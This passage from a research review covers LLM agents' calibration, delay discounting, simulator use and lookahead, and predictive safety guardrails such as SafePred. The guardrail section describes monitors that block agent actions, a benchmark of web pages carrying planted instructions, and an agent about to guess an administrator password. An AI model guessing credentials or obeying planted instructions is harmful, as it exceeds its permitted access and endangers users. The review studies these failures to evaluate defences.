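Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success reduced overconfidence in all three LLMs. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 12 percentage points on failed changes and 11 on successful ones. This improved calibration but did not help distinguish failed changes from successful ones, and a statistical correction to the original estimates improved calibration even more. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed changes than on successful ones, which would help to identify the failures, but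 with so few tasks this difference could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents estimate the chance of success while work was in progress. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent three quarters of the way through, and it fell by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and in those that failed. A lower estimate therefore does not always mean that the agent has noticed something wrong.

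### Learning from past successes and failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran an experiment much like asking students to recall their past projects. They offered each LLM nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that it could complete about half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers showed the LLM its earlier decisions and results, then asked it to estimate its chance of success on the next contract and to accept or decline.

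After eight contracts, every LLM's average forecast was still above 50 percent. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. Its profits rose, although its discrimination did not improve.

Sonnet could earn more without getting better at judging which contracts were more likely to succeed because it had made little use of that ability before. An LLM that accepts every contract breaks even, however well it ranks them. If it declines the half it thinks least likely to succeed, and 60 percent of the rest succeed, it earns an average of 10 cents per contract offered. Some LLMs therefore acted on their record, which recall alone had not led the students to do. Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning to obtain forecasts made before any attempt,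 so the same models might do better in normal use.

Developers can also train an LLM on its record. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight LLM, to state at every step how likely they were to complete a simulated household task. The main part of the reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single forecast. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

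1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent can change only the last term, so it scores best by stating c = p. Such a rule is called a proper scoring rule, and it gives the agent no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The last term also accounts for the gap between the two constant forecasts above, since (0.77 − 0.22)² is 0.30, the difference between 0.47 and 0.17.

Before training, the agent's stated probabilities differed from its actual success rates by an average of 42 percentage points. Training with variants of this reward reduced that gap to under 12 points and improved discrimination. To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara had it attempt the same tasks several times. From the first step, the trained agent's forecasts identified which tasks it was likely to fail. They were worse at distinguishing a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. They would therefore be more useful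 for choosing which tasks to give the agent than for deciding when to stop an attempt that is going wrong.

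## Choosing between sooner and later rewards

An agent can forecast a consequence accurately and still give it too little weight. Suppose an agent books a cheaper evening flight to Lisbon, and the traveler misses the last bus and has to pay for a room at the airport. The agent may not have looked far enough ahead to predict this, or it may have predicted it but given more weight to saving €30 on the flight now than to spending €50 on the room later. An evaluator could test which explanation is right by telling the agent that the traveler would miss the bus. The agent should change the booking if it had overlooked the problem, but not if it gives little weight to later costs.

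Delay discounting is the drop in a reward's value to a person because it comes later, and the size of that drop is the person's time preference.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every month of delay. If A is the amount, D the delay in months and δ the fraction kept each month, its present value is V = A × δᴰ. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value is

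V = A / (1 + kD),

where a larger k means more impatience. The value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and people's choices usually follow this shape. The table compares a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per month and an exponential one who keeps 90 percent of the value each month.

| Reward | Hyperbolic value | Exponential value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 now | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 100 in 12 months | 29.4 | 28.2 |
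| 50 in 24 months | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 in 36 months | 12.2 | 2.3 |

The exponential and hyperbolic discounters both prefer 50 now to 100 in a year. After 24 months are added to both delays, the exponential discounter still prefers the 50, but the hyperbolic discounter now prefers the 100. For the exponential discounter, the extra delay reduces both values by the same proportion, so it cannot change their order. For the hyperbolic discounter, it divides the value of the 50 by 5.8 and the value of the 100 by only 2.4. The hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when the 50 is seven months away, and so may plan to wait for the larger sum but take the smaller one as it gets closer.

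Psychologists often estimate k with the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Its delays are in days, so k is per day. A person who takes $11 today over $30 in a week has a k of at least (30/11 − 1)/7, or about 0.25. Someone who waits 117 days for $55 rather than taking $54 today has a k below 0.00016.

People can choose a sooner reward for reasons other than caring less about the future. In the marshmallow test, children can have one treat now or more if they wait. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) cites evidence that children waited longer partly because they trusted the experimenter to keep the promise. A child who takes the treat right away may therefore value the future as much as other children do but doubt the promise.

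### Imagining the future makes people more patient

People become more patient when they vividly imagine a future event. In *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, Peters and Büchel (2010) had people choose between sooner and later payments while seeing reminders of real events in their future. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* explains that, in this method, the reminder appears with the later payment and names something the person has planned for that day, such as a vacation. The reminders made people more willing to wait, and the amount of imagery they experienced predicted how much their choices changed.

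A later meta-analysis by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles. Imagining the future made choices more farsighted by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.33 to 0.55). If choices are roughly normally distributed, the average person who imagined the future was more farsighted than about 67 percent of people who did not. The effect was larger when the imagined events were positive, vivid and related to the delayed choice.

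Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and chosen accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A reminder of a vacation next to the later payment, for example, is a fairly clear hint. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed each study's purpose and concluded that demand effects were unlikely to explain the whole result. But these ratings were the raters' own judgments, so they are indirect evidence of what participants guessed.

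People may also favor whatever they have just imagined. *Imagine Before You Decide* reports that imagining an option makes people slightly more likely to choose it, even when they liked all the options equally beforehand. When reminders accompany only the later payment, this effect could be mistaken for patience. Researchers could check this by also having people imagine spending the immediate payment.

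Thinking about one's own life in general does not seem to be enough to make people more patient. In three experiments reported in *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found that recalling past events did not reliably do so. K.C., who had amnesia, chose normally between sooner and later rewards, but Rösch and colleagues cite evidence that people with amnesia, unlike healthy people, do not become more patient when asked to imagine the future.

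### Language models on money questionnaires

In early 2025, researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted these estimates closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. A hyperbola tended to fit better for more capable models, but the researchers excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers gave no consistent curve.

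Such models turn out to be common. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave open-weight LLMs with 4 to 70 billion parameters choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week. They fitted each LLM's choices with

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

where d is the extra delay, r is how much larger the later sum is as a fraction of the sooner one, and σ converts the total into a probability. For an orderly discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ positive, so a longer wait requires a larger premium. If b₀ were 0, b₁ −0.01 per day and b₂ 2, the LLM would need 15 percent more to wait 30 days and 30 percent more to wait 60.

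Most of the LLMs did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B needed less extra money for longer delays, while Qwen3-8B came closest to orderly discounting. This test is easier to pass than fitting a hyperbola because it only requires delay and money to push choices in the right directions. An evaluator therefore could not summarize these LLMs' time preferences with a single k.

Stronger models give more usable answers. Ozer and Nti gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 times each per condition. The models' median discount rate k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006 per day. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.013 for people. If the hyperbolic discounting formula holds over a full year, $100 in a year is worth about $17 today at the human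 rate and between $31 and $90 at the models' rates.

### Deadlines, and time preference inside a model

A model can also choose the later reward because it ignored a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with 960 prompts offering $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. In some prompts, a deadline of one to five years meant that only the smaller sum could arrive in time, so even a very patient investor should have taken it.

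Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option in 47 to 53 percent of these cases, mostly because it favored one position in the list. An evaluator who only counted later choices would have recorded these mistakes as patience. Of the 30 models tested, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. The smaller Claude models apparently relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

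The researchers also looked for time preference in the activations of the same Qwen model. They trained probes to distinguish short-term from long-term options, and swapped activations between prompts to see which parts of the network affected the choice. The results pointed to layers 17 to 35, about the upper half of the network, with an especially large effect at layer 24. This region is broad and also carries unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far.

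They then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4, so a model that had been equally likely to give either answer would give the long-term one 77 percent of the time. Reversing the vector made short-term answers more likely. Steering had only a weak effect at layer 26, even though the probe had been most accurate there (99.2 percent).

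The vector also shifted the model's open-ended writing from immediate emergencies to long-term strategy. It may therefore control which time scale the model writes about as well as how it values delay. A model playing a patient person could use the same activations.

### Whose preference the answers express

These models received no money and did not have to wait. Their answers might express their own time preference, or report what a person would choose or what a sensible adviser would recommend.

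*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily instructions change models' choices between sooner and later rewards. The researchers gave 12 models a list of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 down the list. Each model stated where it would first choose to wait. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors and compared the results when the prompt told the model to be future-oriented with those when it told the model to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

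A model that ignores the instruction may not have a firm preference. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, but answers from GPT-4o and a small Llama model varied widely. Following the instruction shows that a model understands what patience means, but it may not show anything more.

When Mazyaki and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, DeepSeek said it had modeled common human decisions, and Qwen3 said it had simulated a plausible human pattern. These explanations came after the answers, so they may not describe how the models chose. Both models also gave different switching points when asked again. But the explanations fit the results of a marshmallow test reported in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026).

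In 19,200 runs, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat a marshmallow for 1 point or wait until minute 19 for 2 points. The researchers gave most agents an age and an appetite for sweets. About 24 percent of agents ate early, half of them at the first opportunity. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. When the researchers removed both traits, nearly every agent waited, so the impatience came mostly from the assigned characters. Time passed only in the text of the prompt, so the agents faced no actual delay.

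Small changes in a conversation can have a similar effect. Ozer and Nti told models to imagine being under pressure and asked for their "honest responses". This raised k by a factor of 2.8 in a new conversation, and by a factor of 12.6 when the same prompt followed a completed questionnaire. Asking for honest answers to questions the model has already answered suggests that the first answers were wrong, so the model may have taken the prompt as a request to change them. This resembles a demand effect, which a study that asked LLMs to imagine the future before choosing would have to rule out.

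The models discount later rewards less steeply than people do (their k is lower), which is some evidence that they do not simply report typical human choices. They could still be giving the answer a financial adviser would recommend. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that writing out its reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. So for most of these models, the questionnaire measures how the model responds to a particular prompt rather than a stable preference.

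### Letting an agent spend its own steps

A better test would use something the agent needs for its work, such as steps, tool calls or computing time. In *PORA* (2026), a controller decides before each action whether an agent gets a short or a long reasoning allowance from a limited budget, so using more now leaves less for later. An evaluator could let the LLM make this decision instead.

Using resources early does not by itself show that an agent is impatient. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with limited energy. Some began by scanning their surroundings, while Qwen3 used most of its energy early and scanned little. Qwen3 may have given too much weight to early progress, or it may have failed to predict that it would run out of energy.

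An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving an agent 100 steps to solve as many small tasks as it can, where each task takes five steps. After the second task, the evaluator offers it 10 extra steps immediately or 20 extra steps after ten more tasks. The agent has 90 steps left, enough for 18 tasks, so it should wait for the later bonus, which will arrive in time and is worth four tasks instead of two. Suppose the evaluator makes the same offer after the fifteenth task to an agent that has received no bonus. That agent has 25 steps left, enough for only five tasks. It would run out of steps before earning the later bonus, so it should take the 10 steps.

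An agent that waits both times is ignoring the limit. One that takes the immediate steps both times may be discounting the future, but the evaluator should first check that the agent understands what it is giving up. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents to estimate a budget as a range or answer "impossible", and a similar question would check this understanding. The agent should also see late bonuses arrive in practice rounds, so that the evaluator does not mistake distrust for impatience.

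If the agent still takes the smaller bonus when waiting would let it solve more tasks, delay lowers the value it places on a resource it uses. That would be a time preference in the behavioral sense, whether or not the agent minds waiting, and it could have come from how far ahead rewards counted during training. The evaluator could estimate k by varying the bonuses and delays. An agent that is indifferent between 10 steps now and 20 after ten tasks has a k of 0.1 per task. Adding the same number of tasks to both delays would test whether the agent's preference reverses.

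The evaluator could also ask the same model, in a separate conversation, which bonus a typical person would take. If the agent's choices matched those predictions even when that meant completing fewer tasks, it would probably be imitating people. If it took the larger bonus whenever that bonus could arrive in time, even though it predicted that people would not, its impatient answers on a questionnaire would be weak evidence of how it behaves on tasks.

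## Agents that can consult a simulator before acting

Planning takes time and computing power, so an agent with limited amounts of either also has to decide how much to plan. People face the same problem, and several experiments suggest that they ration their planning fairly well.

### When another step of thought is worth taking

Another step of thought is worthwhile only if it may change the choice and the expected improvement exceeds the loss from the time and computation used. The *value of a computation* is that expected improvement minus that loss.

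As before, the morning flight brings the total cost of the Lisbon trip to €200. The evening flight brings it to €170 if the traveler catches the last bus and €220 if she misses it. An agent that sees a 30 percent chance of missing the bus expects the evening flight to cost

0.7 × 170 + 0.3 × 220 = €185,

so without checking it would book that flight. If it first runs an exact simulation of the arrival, it can book the evening flight when the bus is still there and the morning flight when it is not, for an expected cost of

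0.7 × 170 + 0.3 × 200 = €179.

The simulation saves €6 on average, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

| Chance of missing the bus | Expected cost without simulating (€) | Expected cost after simulating (€) | Saving (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172.50 | 171.50 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 185.00 | 179.00 | 6.00 |
| 60% | 200.00 | 188.00 | 12.00 |
| 95% | 200.00 | 198.50 | 1.50 |

The saving is largest at 60 percent, where the two flights look equally good. If a simulation cost €2, the agent should run it at 30 and 60 percent but not at 5 or 95. If the morning flight brought the total to €230, a simulation would never be worth running, because the evening flight would be cheaper even with a missed bus.

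Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online chess games in which players spent longer on positions where deep search helped more. Stronger players showed this pattern more clearly. Researchers used a chess engine to estimate how much better a move chosen by deep search would be than one chosen by shallow search. However, they cannot tell from thinking time which moves a player considered.

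### Watching what people look up

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, tracked people's planning by having them click to see each possible outcome. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* had introduced the method. Participants moved a cartoon spider along a three-step route through a web, where each of 16 spots hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking a spot revealed its value but meant a three-second wait. Participants could stop clicking and move the spider whenever they liked.

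The researchers calculated the best clicking strategy for any cost per click, then fitted that cost to each person. The study therefore tests whether people clicked on the right spots and stopped at the right time given their fitted cost, but not whether that cost was sensible.

In the first experiment, 95 people earned an average of 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. Most of their clicks (81.5 percent) continued a route that looked at least as good as any other so far. They tended to stop once one route was well ahead of the next best, when another click was unlikely to change their choice. However, they responded to this lead less strongly than the best strategy would.

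People also adapted to where the important information was. In a second experiment, the largest gains and losses could lie at the start of each route, at the end, or anywhere. When they lay at the end, people clicked past small early losses to reach them. A third experiment let people click on any spot at any time. They inspected the ends first if the largest values were there. If the values were equally large everywhere, they mostly worked forward from the start, and did so more than the best strategy required.

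Callaway and colleagues also tested a simpler strategy that values each click as if it were the last, but it predicted people's clicks poorly. This strategy can stop too early, because two clicks may be worth making together even if neither could change the choice alone.

The web stayed on the screen, so people did not have to remember what they had found. They may plan less well when they have to do it in their heads. But the task closely resembles an AI agent's use of a simulator, because each click gave an exact answer at a known price.

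### Nine models with a simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator to nine vision-language models (which take images as well as text) from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The models attempted four agent tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They also answered four sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, mostly on how objects are arranged in space.

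Each model worked in three modes. In one, it had no information about the simulator. In another, it could choose between simulating an action and taking it. In the third, its instructions required it to simulate every action before taking it.

In the agent tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. When the model proposed an action, the program carried it out in the copy and returned up to three images of the result, leaving the real environment unchanged. The researchers were testing whether agents can use a world model, and an exact copy let them rule out wrong predictions as the cause of a failure. No such copy exists for a photograph, so for the picture questions they used Wan2.1, a video generator that sometimes produced flawed images.

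The table gives the results for the agent tasks, in percent.

| Model | Attempts in which it consulted the optional simulator | Success, simulator hidden | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 | 38 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 | 27 |
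| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 | 24 |

The optional simulator lowered the success rate of six models. The two GPT-5 models gained slightly, but judging by the usage rates, each model made only 684 attempts in each mode, so gains of one or two percentage points could easily be chance. GPT-5's largest gain was on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent. According to the abstract, performance dropped by up to 5 percent, but Llama-4-Maverick, which consulted the simulator almost every time, lost 8 percentage points.

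Every model did worse when it had to use the simulator, though this may be partly because each attempt was limited to 15 turns. In the published procedure, simulating an action uses up a turn, as taking one does. When GPT-5-mini had to simulate, it averaged 13.3 turns and 9.7 simulator calls, which would leave fewer than four turns for real actions. With the simulator hidden, it averaged 7.2 turns, all of them real actions. These figures suggest that the number of steps mattered, although Qian and colleagues judge that it was not a main cause of the differences. A fairer test of compulsory use would set a separate limit for simulations.

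On the picture questions, five of the nine models consulted the video generator in under 1 percent of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Optional access changed no model's average accuracy by more than one percentage point, and requiring models to use the generator raised no model's average accuracy. Judged by the value of a computation, these models were right not to use it, because a low usage rate is a fault only where simulating would have improved the choice.

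### Three kinds of error

Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15 percent of simulated outcomes. They sort the errors into three kinds: simulating the wrong thing or at the wrong time, misreading the result, and failing to use the result to make progress. The third kind was the most common in the agent tasks, where agents repeated the same actions or kept replanning without advancing the task. On the picture questions, models often made vague requests, received ambiguous images and drew the wrong conclusion.

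The breakdown of causes is approximate. GPT-4o, one of the nine models tested, assigned the causes by comparing attempts with and without the simulator. Its main label matched the human one in 82 percent of 60 cases, but the researchers had used those same cases to devise the categories, so agreement on new cases could be lower.

Models also tended to simulate only the answer they already favored. If a model prompts the video generator to show a car turning left, the video will probably show that, whatever the car in the picture was about to do. Such a simulation cannot change the model's answer, but it may make the model more confident in a mistake. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and choosing the one that best fits the picture.

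Attempts with more simulator calls succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated calls as a sign of confusion, but difficult tasks could cause both the extra calls and the failures.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, offer an explanation for such failures. They argue that an LLM reasoning step by step follows a *greedy policy*, meaning that it always makes the myopic choice:

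π(s) = argmaxₐ r(s, a, s′),

where s is the current state, a an action, s′ the state it leads to, and r the immediate score.

A greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose action A looks better than action B, but A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of 1,000 one step later. The greedy policy takes A and gets nothing, however large the reward behind B. A *beam search*, which keeps several partial plans at once, can fail in the same way. If it keeps eight plans and nine useless actions look better than B, it drops B at the first step. Either method would find the reward if it looked one step further before choosing.

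Deeper lookahead can fail in the same way if the reward lies beyond its reach. For a task of H steps and a planner that looks k steps ahead, Wang and colleagues prove that the loss can be at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a 13-step task, a planner looking two steps ahead can miss four such rewards, and one looking five steps ahead can miss two.

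To test the argument, the researchers used questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the agent could go from the film to the director and then to the director's birthplace. Every question had a correct path. The researchers identified "traps", first steps that scored well immediately but led away from the answer or made the path much longer.

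| Method | Chose a trap first (%) | Reached the answer after a first error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 29.7 |

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called FLARE. Before each action, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate 16 possible futures up to three steps deep. An LLM compares and scores these futures, and FLARE uses the scores to rate the first action of each. The agent takes only the best first action, then plans again from the new state. On the CWQ dataset, FLARE raised average accuracy across eight combinations of LLM and agent framework from 59.8 to 71.8 percent.

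These results show that greedy policies fall into traps and that lookahead helps. They are weaker evidence that LLMs reason greedily, because the researchers programmed the greedy baseline to take the action with the best immediate score. An LLM reasoning freely might consider later consequences when it judges an action. The four-in-a-row experiments are more direct evidence on that question, because the LLMs made little use of the deeper moves they wrote out.

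FLARE's design probably also helps explain why simulation improved performance here but not for Qian and colleagues, though the tasks and models differed too. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide when to simulate and how to use the results. With FLARE, a program runs the simulations, compares the alternatives and selects the action, so the LLM cannot ignore the results.

### Training agents to look ahead

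Developers can also train an agent to decide when to simulate. Wang and colleagues report that FLARE raised one agent's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 61.3 to 77.8 percent. But they also report that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, reached 77.4 percent without a search program.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained one LLM as a world model and another as an agent that chooses how many steps to imagine before acting. They first had to work out how much imagining each situation called for. For every action in a set of expert demonstrations, they chose the number of steps k that maximized

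log p(expert's action | current state, k imagined steps) − λk,

where λ is a charge per step. This is close to the value of a computation, with the likelihood of the expert's action standing in for the quality of the choice. Suppose the log probability is −1.2 with no imagined steps, −0.7 with one and −0.6 with two, and λ is 0.2. The scores are −1.2, −0.9 and −1.0, so one step is best. The agent then practiced on the tasks, earning a reward for success and paying a charge for each imagined step.

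With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the method solved 88.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 82.1 percent for the best competing method, a difference of nine tasks out of 140. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, it scored 68.1 percent, compared with 61.2 percent.

Without the final reinforcement learning, the agent's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 71.4 percent. It completed only one more task than an agent that imitated experts and imagined nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is crucial for learning when to imagine. But it may also have improved the agent's actions in general. The main comparison can't separate these effects because it includes no agent that had the same reinforcement learning without imagination.

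The results also show why an agent should not always look as far ahead as it can. The world model's predictions became less accurate with each step, and the agent succeeded most often when it looked three steps ahead. Letting the agent choose the number of steps worked better than any fixed number and used less computation.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter LLM to write a short forecast before each action, with an estimated chance of success, instead of using a separate world model. Their early experiments suggested that fine-tuning on examples of such forecasts teaches a model to produce text that looks like foresight without making it good at predicting.

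They therefore added an earlier stage of training on a very large set of agent records with inserted summaries of what happened next. After fine-tuning, a final stage rewarded the model for correct answers, for predicting events that then occurred, and for calibrated estimates of success. The calibration reward was based on the Brier score, as in Hathidara's experiment. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions that the model answered by searching Wikipedia.

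| Training | No written forecasts (%) | Written forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records, then standard reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Records with summaries of what came next, then standard reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| The same records, then rewards for good forecasts as well | – | 50.6 |

Writing forecasts added 0.9 percentage points after ordinary training and 3.9 after training on the summaries. This supports the claim that a model needs to learn to predict before written forecasts help it much. A version that predicted events but did not estimate the chance of success reached 48.7 percent, so most of the further gain came with the rewards for good forecasts. The best competing method scored 48.4 percent. On competition mathematics, the full method had a much smaller advantage over that method, averaging 29.5 percent against 28.6.

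Higher accuracy does not show that the model used its forecasts. Learning to predict may have improved its choices directly, in which case the forecasts it writes could be a by-product.

### Measuring when agents simulate, how they read the result and whether they act on it

A simulator helps an agent only if the agent consults it when a simulation could improve its choice, reads the result correctly and acts on it. If the agent does these things 80, 90 and 70 percent of the time, simulation improves its choice in only about half of those cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50). An evaluator could not tell from the success rate alone which step to fix.

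An evaluator could test whether an agent simulates selectively by giving it 200 trips to book, in half of which a simulation could change which booking looks best. An agent that consults the simulator on 70 percent of both kinds of trip is not being selective. An agent that consults it on 90 percent of the trips where it could help and 10 percent of the others is selective, even though it runs fewer simulations overall. The evaluator could also add a penalty for each simulation, like the three-second wait that Callaway and colleagues imposed on each click, and then increase it. As the penalty grew, a sensible agent would first give up the simulations that help least.

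To measure how accurately the agent reads a simulation result, the evaluator could ask it whether the simulated traveler caught the bus. If the simulator is an exact copy of the environment, the evaluator knows the correct answer. The evaluator should ask in a duplicate of the session, because asking in the original could prompt the agent to use a result it would otherwise have ignored.

Testing whether the agent acts on the simulator's result requires changing that result. The evaluator could change "caught the bus" to "missed the bus", leave everything else the same, and see whether the agent switches to the morning flight. As a control, the evaluator could change an irrelevant detail, such as the arrival gate, which should not affect the agent's choice of flight.

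The same test would work on forecasts that a model writes for itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could rewrite a forecast before the model chooses its action, then compare that choice with the one it makes after reading the original. If rewriting never changed the model's choices, the gain in accuracy must have come from something other than reading the forecasts.

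## Predicting harm before an agent acts

A simulator can warn that an action will cause harm, as well as help an agent finish its task. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a summary of a staff survey, and the draft still contains the respondents' names. The user wants the report published and the command to publish it is an ordinary one, so the problem becomes clear only when the agent, or a program monitoring it, predicts that anyone will be able to read the names and nobody can reliably take them back.

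A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's actions and can stop them. A reactive guardrail evaluates a proposed action by how it looks now, while a predictive guardrail first predicts what the action would lead to. Prediction should matter most when the harm comes later. For example, an agent might move a draft into a project folder on Monday and send outsiders a link to that folder on Thursday. Neither step looks dangerous on its own, but together they give outsiders access to the draft.

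### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, an LLM serving as the world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts how the screen will change and, separately, how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance by doing something irreversible. It does not simulate the steps in between, because errors would build up.

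The LLM then lists any policies the action would violate and gives a risk score. In the published examples, a score above 0.7 blocks the action, and the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. In one case, an agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password. The world model predicted that the agent would guess by typing the word "password", which could leave a credential in the logs. It scored the risk at 0.8. After the warning, the agent waited for the user to type the password.

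The researchers tested SafePred on two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers tasks in office programs, browsers and code editors. WASP uses web pages with planted text meant to give the agent new instructions. GPT-4o was the agent, and both SafePred and HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, used Qwen3-Max. The table gives percentages of tasks.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, followed policies | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, followed policies | WASP, completed |
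|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

With SafePred, the agent became safer and completed more tasks. Some of the gain in completion probably has little to do with harm, because one of SafePred's policies requires every action to advance the task. In another published case, SafePred detected that an agent was repeating the same clicks and prompted it to try something else. SafePred also nearly doubled the tokens used per task on OS-Harm and tripled the time.

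The evidence is much stronger for immediate risks than for delayed ones. On the 56 OS-Harm tasks with short-term risks, SafePred raised policy compliance from 82.1 to 98.2 percent. On the 44 with long-term risks, such as insecure code, it raised compliance from 93.2 to 100 percent, a gain of only three tasks. With a general safety instruction in the prompt, compliance also reached 100 percent, but the agent completed just one of the 44 tasks. SafePred's reported completion rate on the long-term tasks is 35.0 percent, the same as its rate for all 100 tasks, but the other published figures imply 25 percent (11 of 44), one task more than with no guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

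SafePred did much worse when a rival team tested it. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it to recorded runs in which risk builds up over several steps. It raised an alarm in 37.0 percent of the unsafe runs and 44.4 percent of the safe ones, so its alarms did not help identify the unsafe runs. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 27 runs of each kind. In a live test with 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases, SafePred raised the safety rate on the unsafe cases from 18.8 to 41.7 percent but lowered the completion rate on the harmless ones from 94.2 to 67.3 percent.

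Lin and colleagues compared SafePred with their own guardrail, which had an advantage because they had trained it on other runs from the benchmark that supplied the recorded runs. SafePred also had an advantage in its original tests, because its policies came from the papers that introduced each benchmark. It may do worse without policies that specify which harms to look for.

Lin and colleagues' guardrail also looks ahead, using a small network that predicts risk without describing the future in words. In the live test, it handled 35 of the 48 unsafe cases safely. The best reactive guardrail handled 32 safely and completed the same share of harmless tasks, so this comparison gives little evidence that looking ahead helped.

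### Optional and binding predictions

A guardrail may make an agent safer because its predictions are good or for some other reason. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested three settings to try to find out which.

- With **no prediction**, the agent in the publishing example either notices the names itself or publishes them.
- With **optional prediction**, the agent can ask a world model what would happen. It may learn that the draft exposes private information, but it can still publish.
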